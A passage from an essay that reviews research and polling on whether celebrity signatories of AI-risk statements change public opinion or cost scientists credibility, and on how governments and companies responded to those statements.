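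Readers of an entertainment page got a fairly complete warning this way, and the famous names are almost certainly why it was there. This is good evidence that celebrities bring a warning to new people, though it doesn't show how many. A sample of about a dozen reports from each launch can't show which statement got more coverage, or for how long. That would take a daily count of articles mentioning each statement over several weeks, compared with the amount of AI news at the time. Even then, some of the attention to the extinction statement may reflect interest that already existed, because the BBC wrote in May 2023 that coverage of AI's existential threat had "snowballed" since the pause letter.

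Comments on the gossip site Celebitchy suggest what such readers took from the story. The site reprinted the AP text up to the mention of Bannon and Beck, with the full statement and Russell's comment, under photographs of the Sussexes. Of the dozen or so readers who replied, a few praised the couple, but most wrote about AI. They worried about fake videos of celebrities, chatbots that agree with everything and friends who ask ChatGPT what to have for dinner. Several wanted governments to regulate AI, but none mentioned superintelligence or extinction.

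## Whether famous endorsers change opinions about AI risk

Famous names can get more people to see a warning, make those people more likely to share it, and change what they believe. These effects are easy to confuse. Entertainment pages ran the Associated Press story in 2025, which is evidence that famous names brought the warning to more people, but not that they changed what people believed.

The number of people a warning persuades depends on how many see it and what share of them it convinces. Suppose 10,000 people would read a warning signed only by scientists, and 5% of them, or 500, would become more worried. If adding celebrities tripled the audience but cut the share to 3%, 900 people would become more worried. Adding celebrities would reduce the total only if the share fell below about 1.7%. Most studies measure only audience size or the share convinced, but an organiser needs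 both to judge whether celebrities would help.

### A vaccination campaign on Twitter

The best evidence on whether people pass messages on comes from Indonesia. *Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?* (Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2023) describes a vaccination campaign that the researchers ran on Twitter in 2015 and 2016. They recruited 37 celebrities, including musicians, actors and television personalities, with 11 million followers, as well as nine organisations and 1,032 ordinary people, mostly students. All of them let the researchers post from their accounts, using a stock of 550 tweets that the health ministry had approved.

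Celebrities' tweets spread further because celebrities have more followers. To separate this effect from that of fame itself, the researchers used the way Twitter displayed retweets. Users saw who had written a retweeted message and which of their own contacts had passed it on, but nobody in between. The researchers randomly chose whether a celebrity posted a message directly or retweeted it from an ordinary person. When one of the celebrity's followers retweeted it, that follower's own followers saw the celebrity's name if the celebrity had posted it directly, and otherwise only the ordinary person's. Showing the celebrity's name raised likes and retweets by 72%, even though the message had passed through the same celebrity either way.

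Followers might have chosen different people's messages to pass on, which would bias the comparison, so the researchers also made some students' accounts retweet messages at random. The effect was at least as large in this smaller group, though there were too few cases to rule out chance.

Among a celebrity's direct followers, tweets posted in the celebrity's own name got three times as many likes and retweets as messages the celebrity had only retweeted. The celebrities had not really written either kind, so the difference came from seeming to speak for themselves.

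Signing a statement is more like retweeting, because the celebrity lends a name to somebody else's text. Joseph Gordon-Levitt's video about the superintelligence statement was closer to a tweet of his own. If the Indonesian result carries over, an organiser who wants a warning to spread should ask actors to talk about it on their own accounts as well as sign it.

The researchers also randomly added a source, such as a link or the health ministry's Twitter name, to some tweets. Adding a source reduced retweets by 27%. Alatas and colleagues suggest that people share things partly to show that they can recognise good information, and a visible source gives them less chance to do so. The information may also seem less new. Putting scientists beside an actor could therefore make the actor's message spread less, even if it made the message more believable, since retweet counts don't measure belief.

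To test whether the campaign had taught people anything, the researchers telephoned 2,441 Twitter users when only some of the celebrities had started tweeting. By chance, some users had seen more of the campaign than others. Seeing about 15 extra tweets raised the share who had heard of the campaign's hashtag by a fifth, from a base of under 8%. It also raised the share who knew that the vaccines were made in Indonesia, which matters to Muslims who worry that vaccines contain pig products, by two or three percentage points from 57.5%. Knowledge of three other facts did not improve. Respondents reported more vaccinations among the children of friends, neighbours and relatives, but not among their own children. The researchers call all these results suggestive.

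The telephone survey compares people who saw more of the campaign with people who saw less. It does not compare celebrities with doctors who tweeted equally often, so even the small gains may have come from the information rather than the celebrities' fame. The audience was also easy to persuade, because about 99% of the people surveyed beforehand already thought immunisation important. By contrast, many people who read an AI statement doubt its main claim.

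### A million votes for Barack Obama

The strongest evidence that a celebrity can change what people do comes from the 2008 Democratic presidential primary in the United States. The talk-show host Oprah Winfrey endorsed Barack Obama in May 2007, eight months before voting began. *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes?* (Garthwaite and Moore, 2012) estimated how many votes her endorsement brought him.

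Craig Garthwaite and Timothy Moore estimated where Oprah Winfrey's fans lived from county sales of her magazine in 2005, before she had any public link to Obama. They compared his results across 2,610 counties, controlling for race, age, income, education and many other factors. In states that held ordinary primaries, 10% higher magazine sales were associated with an increase of about a third of a percentage point in Obama's vote share. Across the whole sample, this comes to 1,015,559 extra votes, with a 95% confidence interval from 423,123 to 1,596,995. The central estimate is about 3% of all votes cast, and even the lower bound exceeds Obama's lead of 278,966 over Hillary Clinton in the same states.

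People who buy Winfrey's magazine might have liked Obama anyway, but its sales did not predict support for him in a 2004 Illinois primary or for Democrats in Senate elections. Of two magazines with similar readers, one had sales that did not predict support for him in 2008, and the other sold more where his support was lower. Donations to Obama also rose more after the endorsement in counties where Winfrey's magazine sold well. These checks make the estimate fairly convincing, though it comes from comparing counties, not from a randomised experiment.

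Garthwaite and Moore think their figure is probably an upper bound for celebrities in general. When Winfrey chose *Anna Karenina* for her book club, sales rose from about 12,000 copies in three months to 643,000 in the next three. She had also never endorsed a candidate before, so her fans had reason to notice. By contrast, several of the artists who signed the superintelligence statement had already signed other texts about AI.

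A 2010 North Carolina State University report, cited by KQED, found that endorsements by George Clooney and Angelina Jolie did not help political candidates. NPR Illinois (2024) describes Oprah Winfrey as the one notable exception to a lack of evidence that stars make any difference in presidential races.

An endorsement can also change a vote without changing a belief. Obama and Clinton had similar policies, so a Democrat who liked them both could let Winfrey's endorsement decide their vote. Garthwaite and Moore doubt that she would have had the same influence in a general election, where the candidates disagree more. Her endorsement is a better comparison for a celebrity prompting someone who already wants AI regulated to sign a petition they had never considered than for a celebrity persuading someone who finds extinction by AI absurd.

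Asking people whether a celebrity has influenced them is not much use. In a 2007 Pew poll that Garthwaite and Moore cite, 69% of respondents thought Winfrey's endorsement of Obama would not affect their own vote, but 60% thought it would help him.

Endorsements can also lose votes for a candidate. Garthwaite and Moore describe a field experiment by Kevin Arceneaux and Robin Kolodny, who told voters in Pennsylvania that a liberal group had endorsed two Democratic candidates. Republicans became less likely to vote for them. This supports the worry that a partisan signatory drives away people on the other side, though the endorser was a political group, not an actor.

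Climate change is a closer comparison to AI, because the public also has to decide whether to believe a scientific warning. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, cite J. M. Nolan's study of *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 film in which former vice-president Al Gore explains global warming. Nolan found that the film increased knowledge, concern and willingness to reduce greenhouse gases. However, either Gore's fame or the film's argument could have changed viewers' minds, whereas readers of a list of signatories see only the names unless they click on something else.

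### Surveys on the pause letter and the extinction statement

In April 2023 the think tank Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults about the pause letter. It told them that "some" technology leaders had signed and that others disagreed, and 51% supported a pause. The polling company YouGov had found 58% to 61% support using three different wordings, one of which mentioned more than 1,000 signatories.

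YouGov's three results were within three points of each other, including one that gave the opposing view, so mentioning 1,000 signatories can't have mattered much there. The gap between the two pollsters may come from their samples or from other differences in wording rather than from the longer list. The wordings also concerned technology leaders, not artists.

The think tank did another survey on 2 and 3 June, just after the extinction statement came out. Of 2,407 adults, 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. This does not show that the signatories persuaded anyone, because nobody had asked the same question before the statement's release.

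A better test is a question about everyday worry that Rethink Priorities asked in both April and June. In April, 71% of Americans worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all, compared with 68% in June. A randomly chosen June respondent would be more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent about 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The statement and the news about it had barely affected how worried people were, at least within a few days. But most of that news was about scientists and executives, so this comparison is a poor test of whether artists can change opinions.

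Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the reasons given by the 31% who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems are more important | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
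| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The idea comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

None of these reasons is about who signed. The last row represents only two people, which implies that roughly 330 people disagreed in all. Since the researchers included a reason that only two people mentioned, they would probably have included complaints about celebrities or executives if more than a few people had made them. The closest published comment is "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies", which mocks people who worry about AI but doesn't object to their fame.

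The answers give little support to the idea that the wrong names put people off, although people don't always know why they hold an opinion, and some respondents may not have known who the signatories were. The answers also give little support to the idea that famous names would persuade people, because a signature doesn't address most of these objections, such as that the danger is far off or that people could switch the machine off.

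Among those who disagreed, 43% of younger people thought other problems were more important, compared with 28% of older people, and many respondents had climate change in mind. An organiser who hopes musicians will win over young people would need those musicians to explain why AI deserves attention as well.

### Videos, a talk and a test of slogans

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes the only AI study here that used famous people as messengers. The organisation, which campaigns to reduce extinction risks, tested news items on 500 American and Dutch adults in ten groups of 50. Each person read an article or watched a video and answered the same questions before and after. One video showed Elon Musk and was billed as his "last warning", and another was a CNN report on the physicist Stephen Hawking. The articles came from Vox, Salon and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

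People's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The videos raised it by 4.8 points more than the articles did. Musk and Hawking may explain the difference, but the videos also differed from the articles in format, length and argument. Separating these effects would require a third video in which an unknown researcher reads Musk's words.

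The study had no control group, and people who answer the same question twice may guess which answer the researchers want. Hawking was also a scientist and Musk runs technology companies, so viewers could have believed them because they seemed knowledgeable. That makes both results hard to apply to a musician such as Kate Bush.

A later study suggests that people's estimates can rise about as much without a celebrity. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. The event lasted about an hour, including a discussion in which the host raised counterarguments and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people surveyed both before and after it. Their average estimate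 of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

This 6.4-point increase is close to the 6.8 points in the earlier study. The comparison is rough, because the Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and neither study had a control group. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote the paper. But he is not widely known, and his listeners spent most of their time on the argument.

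Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. If famous endorsers bring in people who would otherwise never hear the argument, they are bringing in the people most likely to change their minds. Their influence would then come from getting people to hear the argument, so their names would have little effect on a list that people glance at and forget.

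The argument also competes with other worries about AI. On 20 and 21 October 2025, just before the superintelligence statement came out, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked from each set the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition.

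Each respondent had 60 views spread over 18 messages, so they saw a typical message three or four times. A message scored well if people often picked it as the best and seldom as the worst. Jobs ranked first overall and existential risk last. Existential risk was last or second to last in most demographic groups, but ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages against each other, so a message can come last and still persuade people. The lead researchers also work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants campaigners to focus on everyday harms, and the result supports that position. Still, the result is a problem for anyone planning to spread an extinction warning through celebrities, because a famous name might draw people to the message least likely to make them act.

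The researchers also varied the style of the messages. Among messages about jobs and children, those that stated a concrete risk did better than those that appealed to consensus or to what other people think. A list of signatories is an appeal of the second kind. However, the researchers did not test a message with famous names, and people may find a prince's endorsement more interesting than an anonymous "most experts agree".

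Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches as a measure of attention. Between August 2021 and September 2025, searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its statement. They rose from a very low level and soon fell back, while searches for "AI regulation" hardly changed. Later stories about teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots drew far more searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked even though Grimes was mostly absent from the news, so artists are evidently not necessary for a brief burst of attention.

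### Opinions before the superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute's own poll measured American public opinion before the celebrity signatures of 2025 became public. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports interviews with 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October, more than two weeks before the statement's launch. The institute had an interest in the result because it published the poll to support its statement.

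The famous signatories cannot have influenced the 64% who opposed developing superhuman AI at least until it was proven safe, because those people gave their opinion before anyone had read the signatories' names. Since most people already leaned toward the signatories' position when asked, the signatories had less persuading to do. They still had to make people care enough to act.

Many of those opinions were probably not very firm. Before answering, respondents read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", and some may never have considered the matter until then. Two-thirds then called potential extinction a good reason not to build such systems. This is compatible with extinction coming last in the message test, because people can accept that reason and still be more likely to sign a petition about their children.

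Survey respondents most trusted AI researchers at universities and international bodies for guidance on AI safety, followed by researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody. This share was higher among conservatives (29%), people who had never used AI (35%) and, less predictably, people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact (30%). It is not obvious that the very concerned people who trust nobody would trust an actor more than a professor.

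Bryson Gillette's poll lists no entertainers among the most trusted guides on AI, but people can still notice a musician they don't trust on AI safety. The poll also found that social media and traditional news were among the main places where people got information about AI, and famous people get a lot of attention in both. This fits the rest of the evidence, which shows much more clearly that fame helps spread a message than that it helps convince people.

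### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have given randomly chosen readers the same AI statement with different names underneath. The AI studies above each changed the message, changed several things at once, or only asked for opinions.

A simple experiment could test whether famous endorsers change opinions about AI risk. Researchers would show some readers the superintelligence statement with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as signatories, others with Stephen Fry and Kate Bush, others with all four, and others with no names. They would record separately who opened the statement, who shared it and how likely each person thought extinction was. Another group could see Steve Bannon's name, to measure how much it lowers support among Democrats and raises it among Republicans.

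An experiment to test whether famous signatories change opinions about AI risk would need to be fairly large. If 59% of people agree with a statement signed only by scientists, detecting a five-point change takes about 1,500 people in each group, using the usual standard of 80% power at the 5% significance level. Detecting a two-point change takes about 9,400. Rethink Priorities' June 2023 survey had enough people for two groups of about 1,200, so it could have detected a large effect of famous names but would probably have missed a small one.

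## Whether researchers lose credibility by signing beside celebrities

A famous signatory who changes nobody's mind about AI could still make readers trust the scientists on the same list less. Geoffrey Hinton might seem less serious for signing beside Kate Bush, or partisan for signing beside Steve Bannon.

Members of the public might decide that Hinton knows less than they had thought, or that he cares more about a cause than about the evidence. Supporters of one party might start to see him as an opponent. Congressional staff might stop calling AI researchers for advice, and other scientists might avoid working with colleagues who sign such statements. Researchers who never signed could lose credibility too, if readers blame the whole field. The experiments closest to this question measure opinion among the general public, sometimes split by party. They leave out legislators and fellow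 scientists, whose good opinion probably matters more to most researchers' careers.

No published experiment appears to have tested how listing a scientist's name beside a celebrity's affects trust in the scientist. Researchers have tested how trust changes when scientists ask for a policy, when a journal takes a side in an election, and when a university works with a distrusted company. Signing the superintelligence statement involves asking for a policy and sharing a list with famous people, but not endorsing a candidate or doing research with the other signatories.

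### Asking for a policy

In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested how much a scientist can advocate before people trust him less. According to Jacobs, in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, 1,235 Americans read a short biography of a fictional Dr Dave Wilson, who was either a climate scientist or a television station's chief meteorologist. Each then read one of six Facebook posts by him. In the mildest, he reported that carbon dioxide in the air had passed 400 parts per million. In three others he added the risks of climate change, the pros and cons of two policies, or a general call to act. In the last two he asked for either limits on power-plant emissions or more nuclear power stations.

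Only the nuclear post made Wilson less credible. Just over half of Americans opposed new nuclear plants at the time, and Kotcher's team thought readers might have suspected him of using climate change as an excuse to build them. Most of the posts also did not change trust in climate scientists as a group. Simon Donner, a climate scientist quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017), welcomed the findings but warned colleagues not to take them as a "green light" to say anything they liked.

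One of Kotcher's co-authors gave further reasons for caution in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. Participants rated all of Wilson's posts as more scientific than political, so the results may not hold for openly partisan remarks. Conservatives found him less credible whether or not he advocated anything. Wilson also controlled his own message, whereas scientists who join a march depend on how news outlets describe it. People who sign open letters depend on news coverage too, as Bruce Schneier found when he saw the headlines about the extinction statement.

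Several of the same researchers then tested whether the topic matters. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, showed 2,453 Americans a newspaper opinion piece by Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. He gave only the facts, or added a proposal most people would accept, or added a divisive one. For flu, the mild proposal was a law requiring hand-washing signs, and the divisive one was a law requiring everybody to have a yearly flu jab.

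Wilson scored 0.38 points lower on an eight-point scale when he called for compulsory flu jabs than when he gave only the facts. But he scored 0.26 points higher with a divisive proposal on severe weather, and 0.28 and 0.29 points higher with mild proposals on severe weather and climate change, respectively. The other four comparisons showed no clear change. Much of the effect depended on what people thought his motives were, including whether he wanted to serve the public.

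The extinction statement resembles Wilson's general call to act, which did not harm his credibility. The pause letter and the superintelligence statement ask for something specific, so their effect on signatories' credibility should depend on how divisive the request is. Beall and colleagues call a proposal divisive if it splits people along ideological lines. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that in early 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. By that measure, AI regulation is closer to the hand-washing signs than to compulsory vaccination. A prohibition goes well beyond regulation, though, and could still divide people once politicians argue about its details.

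A recent Dutch experiment found that advocacy slightly increased a scientist's credibility. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, asked 996 adults to read a text by a fictional professor on why gardens with plants are better for the climate than tiled ones. In one version he only explained the science. In the other he also told readers to remove their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. Readers of the second version rated him more credible, by at most about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, mainly because he seemed more sensitive and more concerned about society. They were not more inclined to remove their tiles.

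Compared with the neutral text, the advocacy text tended to slightly lower the professor's credibility among people who worried little about climate change and slightly raise it among those who worried a lot. This happened even though garden tiles are among the least controversial topics in climate policy.

The professor's own garden may have mattered too. van Sebille and colleagues cite research by Shahzeen Attari and colleagues, who found that people trust a climate scientist much less if they hear that the scientist has a large carbon footprint. If the same is true of AI, researchers who sign a warning but keep building the most powerful systems risk more credibility through that inconsistency than by signing beside a pop star. The risk is much smaller for Hinton, who had left Google.

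### Taking a side

The largest loss of trust in any of these experiments came from an election endorsement. In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. For *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 Americans the following summer and randomly assigned half to read about the endorsement and half to read about the journal's new page design. The analysis covers the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Donald Trump.

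| Outcome | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| American scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| American scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |

The figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. By that measure, the drop in Trump supporters' belief that *Nature* was well informed was about three times the drop that compulsory flu jabs caused for Dr Wilson. All four drops among Trump supporters were too large to explain by chance, but only the first of the gains among Biden supporters was.

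The endorsement also made Trump supporters less likely to seek information from *Nature*. When offered articles on how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants, 37% of those who had not heard about the endorsement asked for one from the journal. Hearing about it cut that share by 14 percentage points. Although the endorsement reduced trust in the journal, there was little sign that it improved anyone's opinion of Biden.

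Trump supporters also lost trust in American scientists as a group, even though the scientists had not endorsed anybody. That loss was about 15% to 25% as large as the loss of trust in *Nature*, depending on the question. Zhang warns that this may happen only with very prominent journals, which people may take to represent science as a whole. People might see Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as representing their field in the same way.

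Another experiment had a similar result. The Conversation's *When scientific journals take sides during an election* reports that scientific journals' endorsements of Biden lowered trust in science, mostly among conservatives. People's stated willingness to follow scientific advice on things like face masks fell along with trust.

Signing the superintelligence statement is a much weaker political signal than *Nature*'s endorsement, which told Trump supporters to vote against their own candidate. The statement supports no candidate, and its signatories include Susan Rice as well as Bannon. A Democrat who dislikes Bannon learns that Hinton agrees with Bannon about one technology. Researchers could plausibly lose some credibility with Democrats who see only Bannon's name, but probably far less than Zhang found for *Nature*.

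### Working with a distrusted partner

*Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (Besley, McCright and colleagues, 2017) reports the closest test of guilt by association. Each of 526 participants read about a planned study of whether small amounts of trans fats in food are harmful. The study would be run by one of the 15 possible combinations of the cereal company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government health agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning non-profit. Participants rated how fairly they expected the partners to conduct the research. A second experiment asked 627 other people about a study of genetically modified (GM) grain.

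Adding Kellogg's lowered the fairness score by 0.92 points out of 7 in the trans-fat experiment and by 0.73 in the other. Adding the non-profit raised it by 0.41 and 0.27, respectively. Adding Purdue made no clear difference, so including a respectable university did not offset the drop caused by the company.

The published scores also allow a rough test of the earlier argument that people judge a list by averaging its names. If people do this, a partnership should score about the same as the average of its members' individual scores.

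| Partnership | Trans fats: average of members alone | Trans fats: actual score | GM grain: average of members alone | GM grain: actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kellogg's and Purdue | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Kellogg's and the agency | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Kellogg's and the non-profit | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| All four | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Most of the actual scores are a little below the average, as if people gave Kellogg's slightly more weight than its partners. Those small gaps could be chance, since each combination had only about 26 to 50 raters. But Purdue working with Kellogg's scored about a point lower than Purdue alone in both experiments, as the dilution argument predicts.

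Stephen Fry's role is not comparable to that of Kellogg's, however. In a third experiment, Besley and colleagues asked people to explain their views, and 69% of those who saw a partnership with Kellogg's called the company a problematic partner. They gave financial examples, such as the company's incentive to skew the results for profit. Kellogg's would have helped to carry out the research, whereas Fry had no part in Hinton's work on neural networks and can't alter its results.

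Kellogg's is more like the company heads who signed the extinction statement, such as Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, than like the celebrities. Readers who suspected in 2023 that the statement was marketing reasoned much like the people who distrusted Kellogg's. Scientists who signed it therefore probably risked more credibility by appearing beside the executives than beside Grimes.

Participants also rated the partnership as a whole, not Purdue itself, so some may have thought the joint study unreliable without thinking any worse of the university. Similarly, a reader could find the 2025 list silly and still believe Hinton in an interview on his own.

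### Trust in AI scientists

How much credibility researchers can lose depends on how much trust they start with. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compares three groups of scientists using surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. In each survey, more than 1,500 American adults rated scientists from 1 to 5 on 13 points. Higher scores are better on every point, including unintended consequences.

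| Rating | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives, all points | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |

Americans think AI scientists are competent but doubt that their work will have the intended results. These ratings hardly changed between 2024 and 2025. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, university AI researchers were among the most trusted sources of advice on AI safety. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because "AI scientists" also includes people who work for AI companies, and the poll compared sources of advice with each other.

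Adding celebrities to a list of signatories lowers its average credibility less when readers have little trust in the experts to begin with. In the earlier example, experts scored 8 out of 10 and celebrities 3, so mixing ten of each lowered the average by 2.5 points. A trustworthiness score of 2.97 on a scale from 1 to 5 is equivalent to about 4.9 on a scale from 0 to 10. If experts scored 4.9, the same mix would lower the average by only about 1 point. Readers may well rate Hinton above the typical AI scientist, in which case he has more to lose than his colleagues.

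Signing a warning might even raise trust in AI researchers. The public's main complaint is about unintended consequences, and a researcher who signs admits that those consequences could be terrible. Speakers can also gain trust when they seem to act against their own interests, according to earlier research that Beall and colleagues cite. An AI researcher who asks for limits on the field's most ambitious goal fits that description well, whoever else has signed.

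AI scientists have the most credibility to lose by appearing partisan. Ideology explained 31% of the variation in people's views of climate scientists but only 2% for AI scientists in 2025. In Zhang's experiment, the endorsement did two to three times as much damage among Trump supporters who had thought the endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure it had happened. Most Americans have no strong reason to think of AI scientists as Democrats or Republicans, so a clearly partisan act would surprise them. Signing beside politicians from both sides is not clearly partisan, but an organiser who recruited only one side would be taking a serious risk.

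The most recent of these ratings date from February 2025, eight months before the superintelligence statement. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 Americans about AI's effects and regulation, but not about their trust in Hinton or the other scientists who signed. Only 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years, while 42% expected a negative one. Support for regulation in both parties suggests that the statement had not made the issue purely partisan.

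A new survey of trust in AI scientists would not settle the matter either. Suppose the statement made everyone who heard of it rate AI scientists half a point less trustworthy, which would be a very large effect. If 10% of Americans heard of it, the national average would fall by 0.05 points. With surveys of this size, a difference of less than about 0.08 points could easily be due to chance, so the fall would not be detectable. About 17% of the country would have to hear of the statement before a survey could detect the effect.

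A larger change would be hard to attribute to the statement, because stories about chatbots and suicide, new data centres and fears about jobs could all have affected how people see AI scientists. Trust in science was also changing before the statement, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Annenberg survey finds public perceptions of scientists' credibility slips*. Comparing AI scientists with other scientists over the same period would account for the general trend but not for the effect of news about AI. Only a randomised experiment could isolate the effect of the names. The one proposed earlier, with different signatories under the same text, would need two more questions, one on how far readers trust Hinton and one on how far they trust AI researchers who did not sign.

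### Researchers who declined or had regrets

If celebrities embarrassed the scientists, we would expect some to have refused to sign because of them or to have regretted signing afterwards. Schneier is the clearest case of regret, and in his post he blamed his own reading of the sentence. He also agreed with Lazar, Howard and Narayanan that more urgent risks from AI deserve more weight, and he quoted his 2018 book, in which he was "less worried about AI" than about technologies already in use. He mentioned neither Grimes nor the executives.

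His decision to avoid group statements seems to be more a complaint about losing control of the message than about the other signatories. Headline writers would have picked out the word "extinction" even if every other signatory had been a computer scientist.

Researchers who publicly opposed the statements, such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, also gave reasons that had nothing to do with fame.

Several heads of AI companies signed the 2023 extinction statement but turned down the 2025 superintelligence statement, which had many more celebrity signatories. This is only partial evidence that celebrities put people off signing, because the statements also differed in content. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* divides people who worry about AI into two camps, one of which opposes racing to superintelligence. Members of both camps could accept the 2023 statement, but only opponents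 of the race could accept the 2025 call for a prohibition. Chief executives whose companies are trying to build superintelligence therefore had a reason to refuse regardless of which celebrities signed.

Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell signed both statements. They had little to fear from sharing a list with Grimes in 2023, when most reporters ignored her, and their reputations are secure enough to survive some teasing. A junior researcher without a permanent job might be more cautious. Van Sebille and colleagues cite a survey in which 58% of scientists said they were willing to engage in climate advocacy but only 29% did so. Some of those who hold back fear a reprimand from their institution or their peers.

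More researchers probably refuse to sign because of the celebrities than say so publicly. A researcher who agrees with a warning but doesn't want to appear beside a pop star has little to gain by explaining why, since it would insult allies and give critics something to quote. The organisers are better placed to find out how many refuse for this reason, because they know whom they approached before each launch. They could publish how many researchers declined and the reasons they gave, without naming anyone.

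## What followed mixed lists and single-group letters

Organisers collect signatures to get governments and companies to act, so it is fair to judge a list partly by how officials and executives responded. In 2026, AI company staff, company heads and online video creators each issued their own warnings, which can be roughly compared with the mixed lists.

### Replies to the mixed lists

Two governments responded to the extinction statement within days, in friendly but vague terms. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared it on Twitter and wrote, "The government is looking very carefully at this." When reporters asked about it, Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, said that "we must first mitigate" AI's risks to seize its opportunities.

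That November the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. A group photograph in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) shows Sunak and the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, with four signatories of the extinction statement: Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio. The caption names nobody from film or music. The statement may have made it easier to hold a summit about catastrophic risks, but these four hardly needed it to get an invitation, and Altman had met President Biden before he signed. Their request was also easy to meet, since the signatories asked only that the world make the risk a priority, and a summit comes close to that.

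The pause letter's signatories asked for much more, but Semafor noted in 2025 that Silicon Valley had not heeded the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he thought a pause made little sense at the time because he couldn't see what anyone would do with the extra months. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or mount cyberattacks to any significant degree, he argued, so studying them for such dangers would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

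That explanation has nothing to do with who signed the letter, though it is convenient for Amodei, whose company was competing with OpenAI. It also leaves out the part of the Future of Life Institute's proposal under which companies would spend the pause writing shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. Amodei himself now asks for common standards and outside evaluators.

The superintelligence statement got a cooler reception. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, dismissed it as a "Stop AI" letter, and the company heads Max Tegmark had written to did not sign. Its main demand reached Congress. By September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). This was not necessarily because of the statement, since lawmakers also had a run of security incidents and an approaching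 election to consider. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) mentions a ban on superintelligent AI among several "loose proposals" but reports no firm plan to regulate.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. The statement's central word is now harder to use, because an American official who hears of a prohibition on superintelligence could easily take it for a ban on every chatbot.

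### The letter from AI company staff

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, and the number of signatories later reached 1,386. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, after which AI could improve faster than people could understand or control it. Companies and countries are reluctant to slow down alone because their rivals would get ahead. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that would let everyone slow down together.

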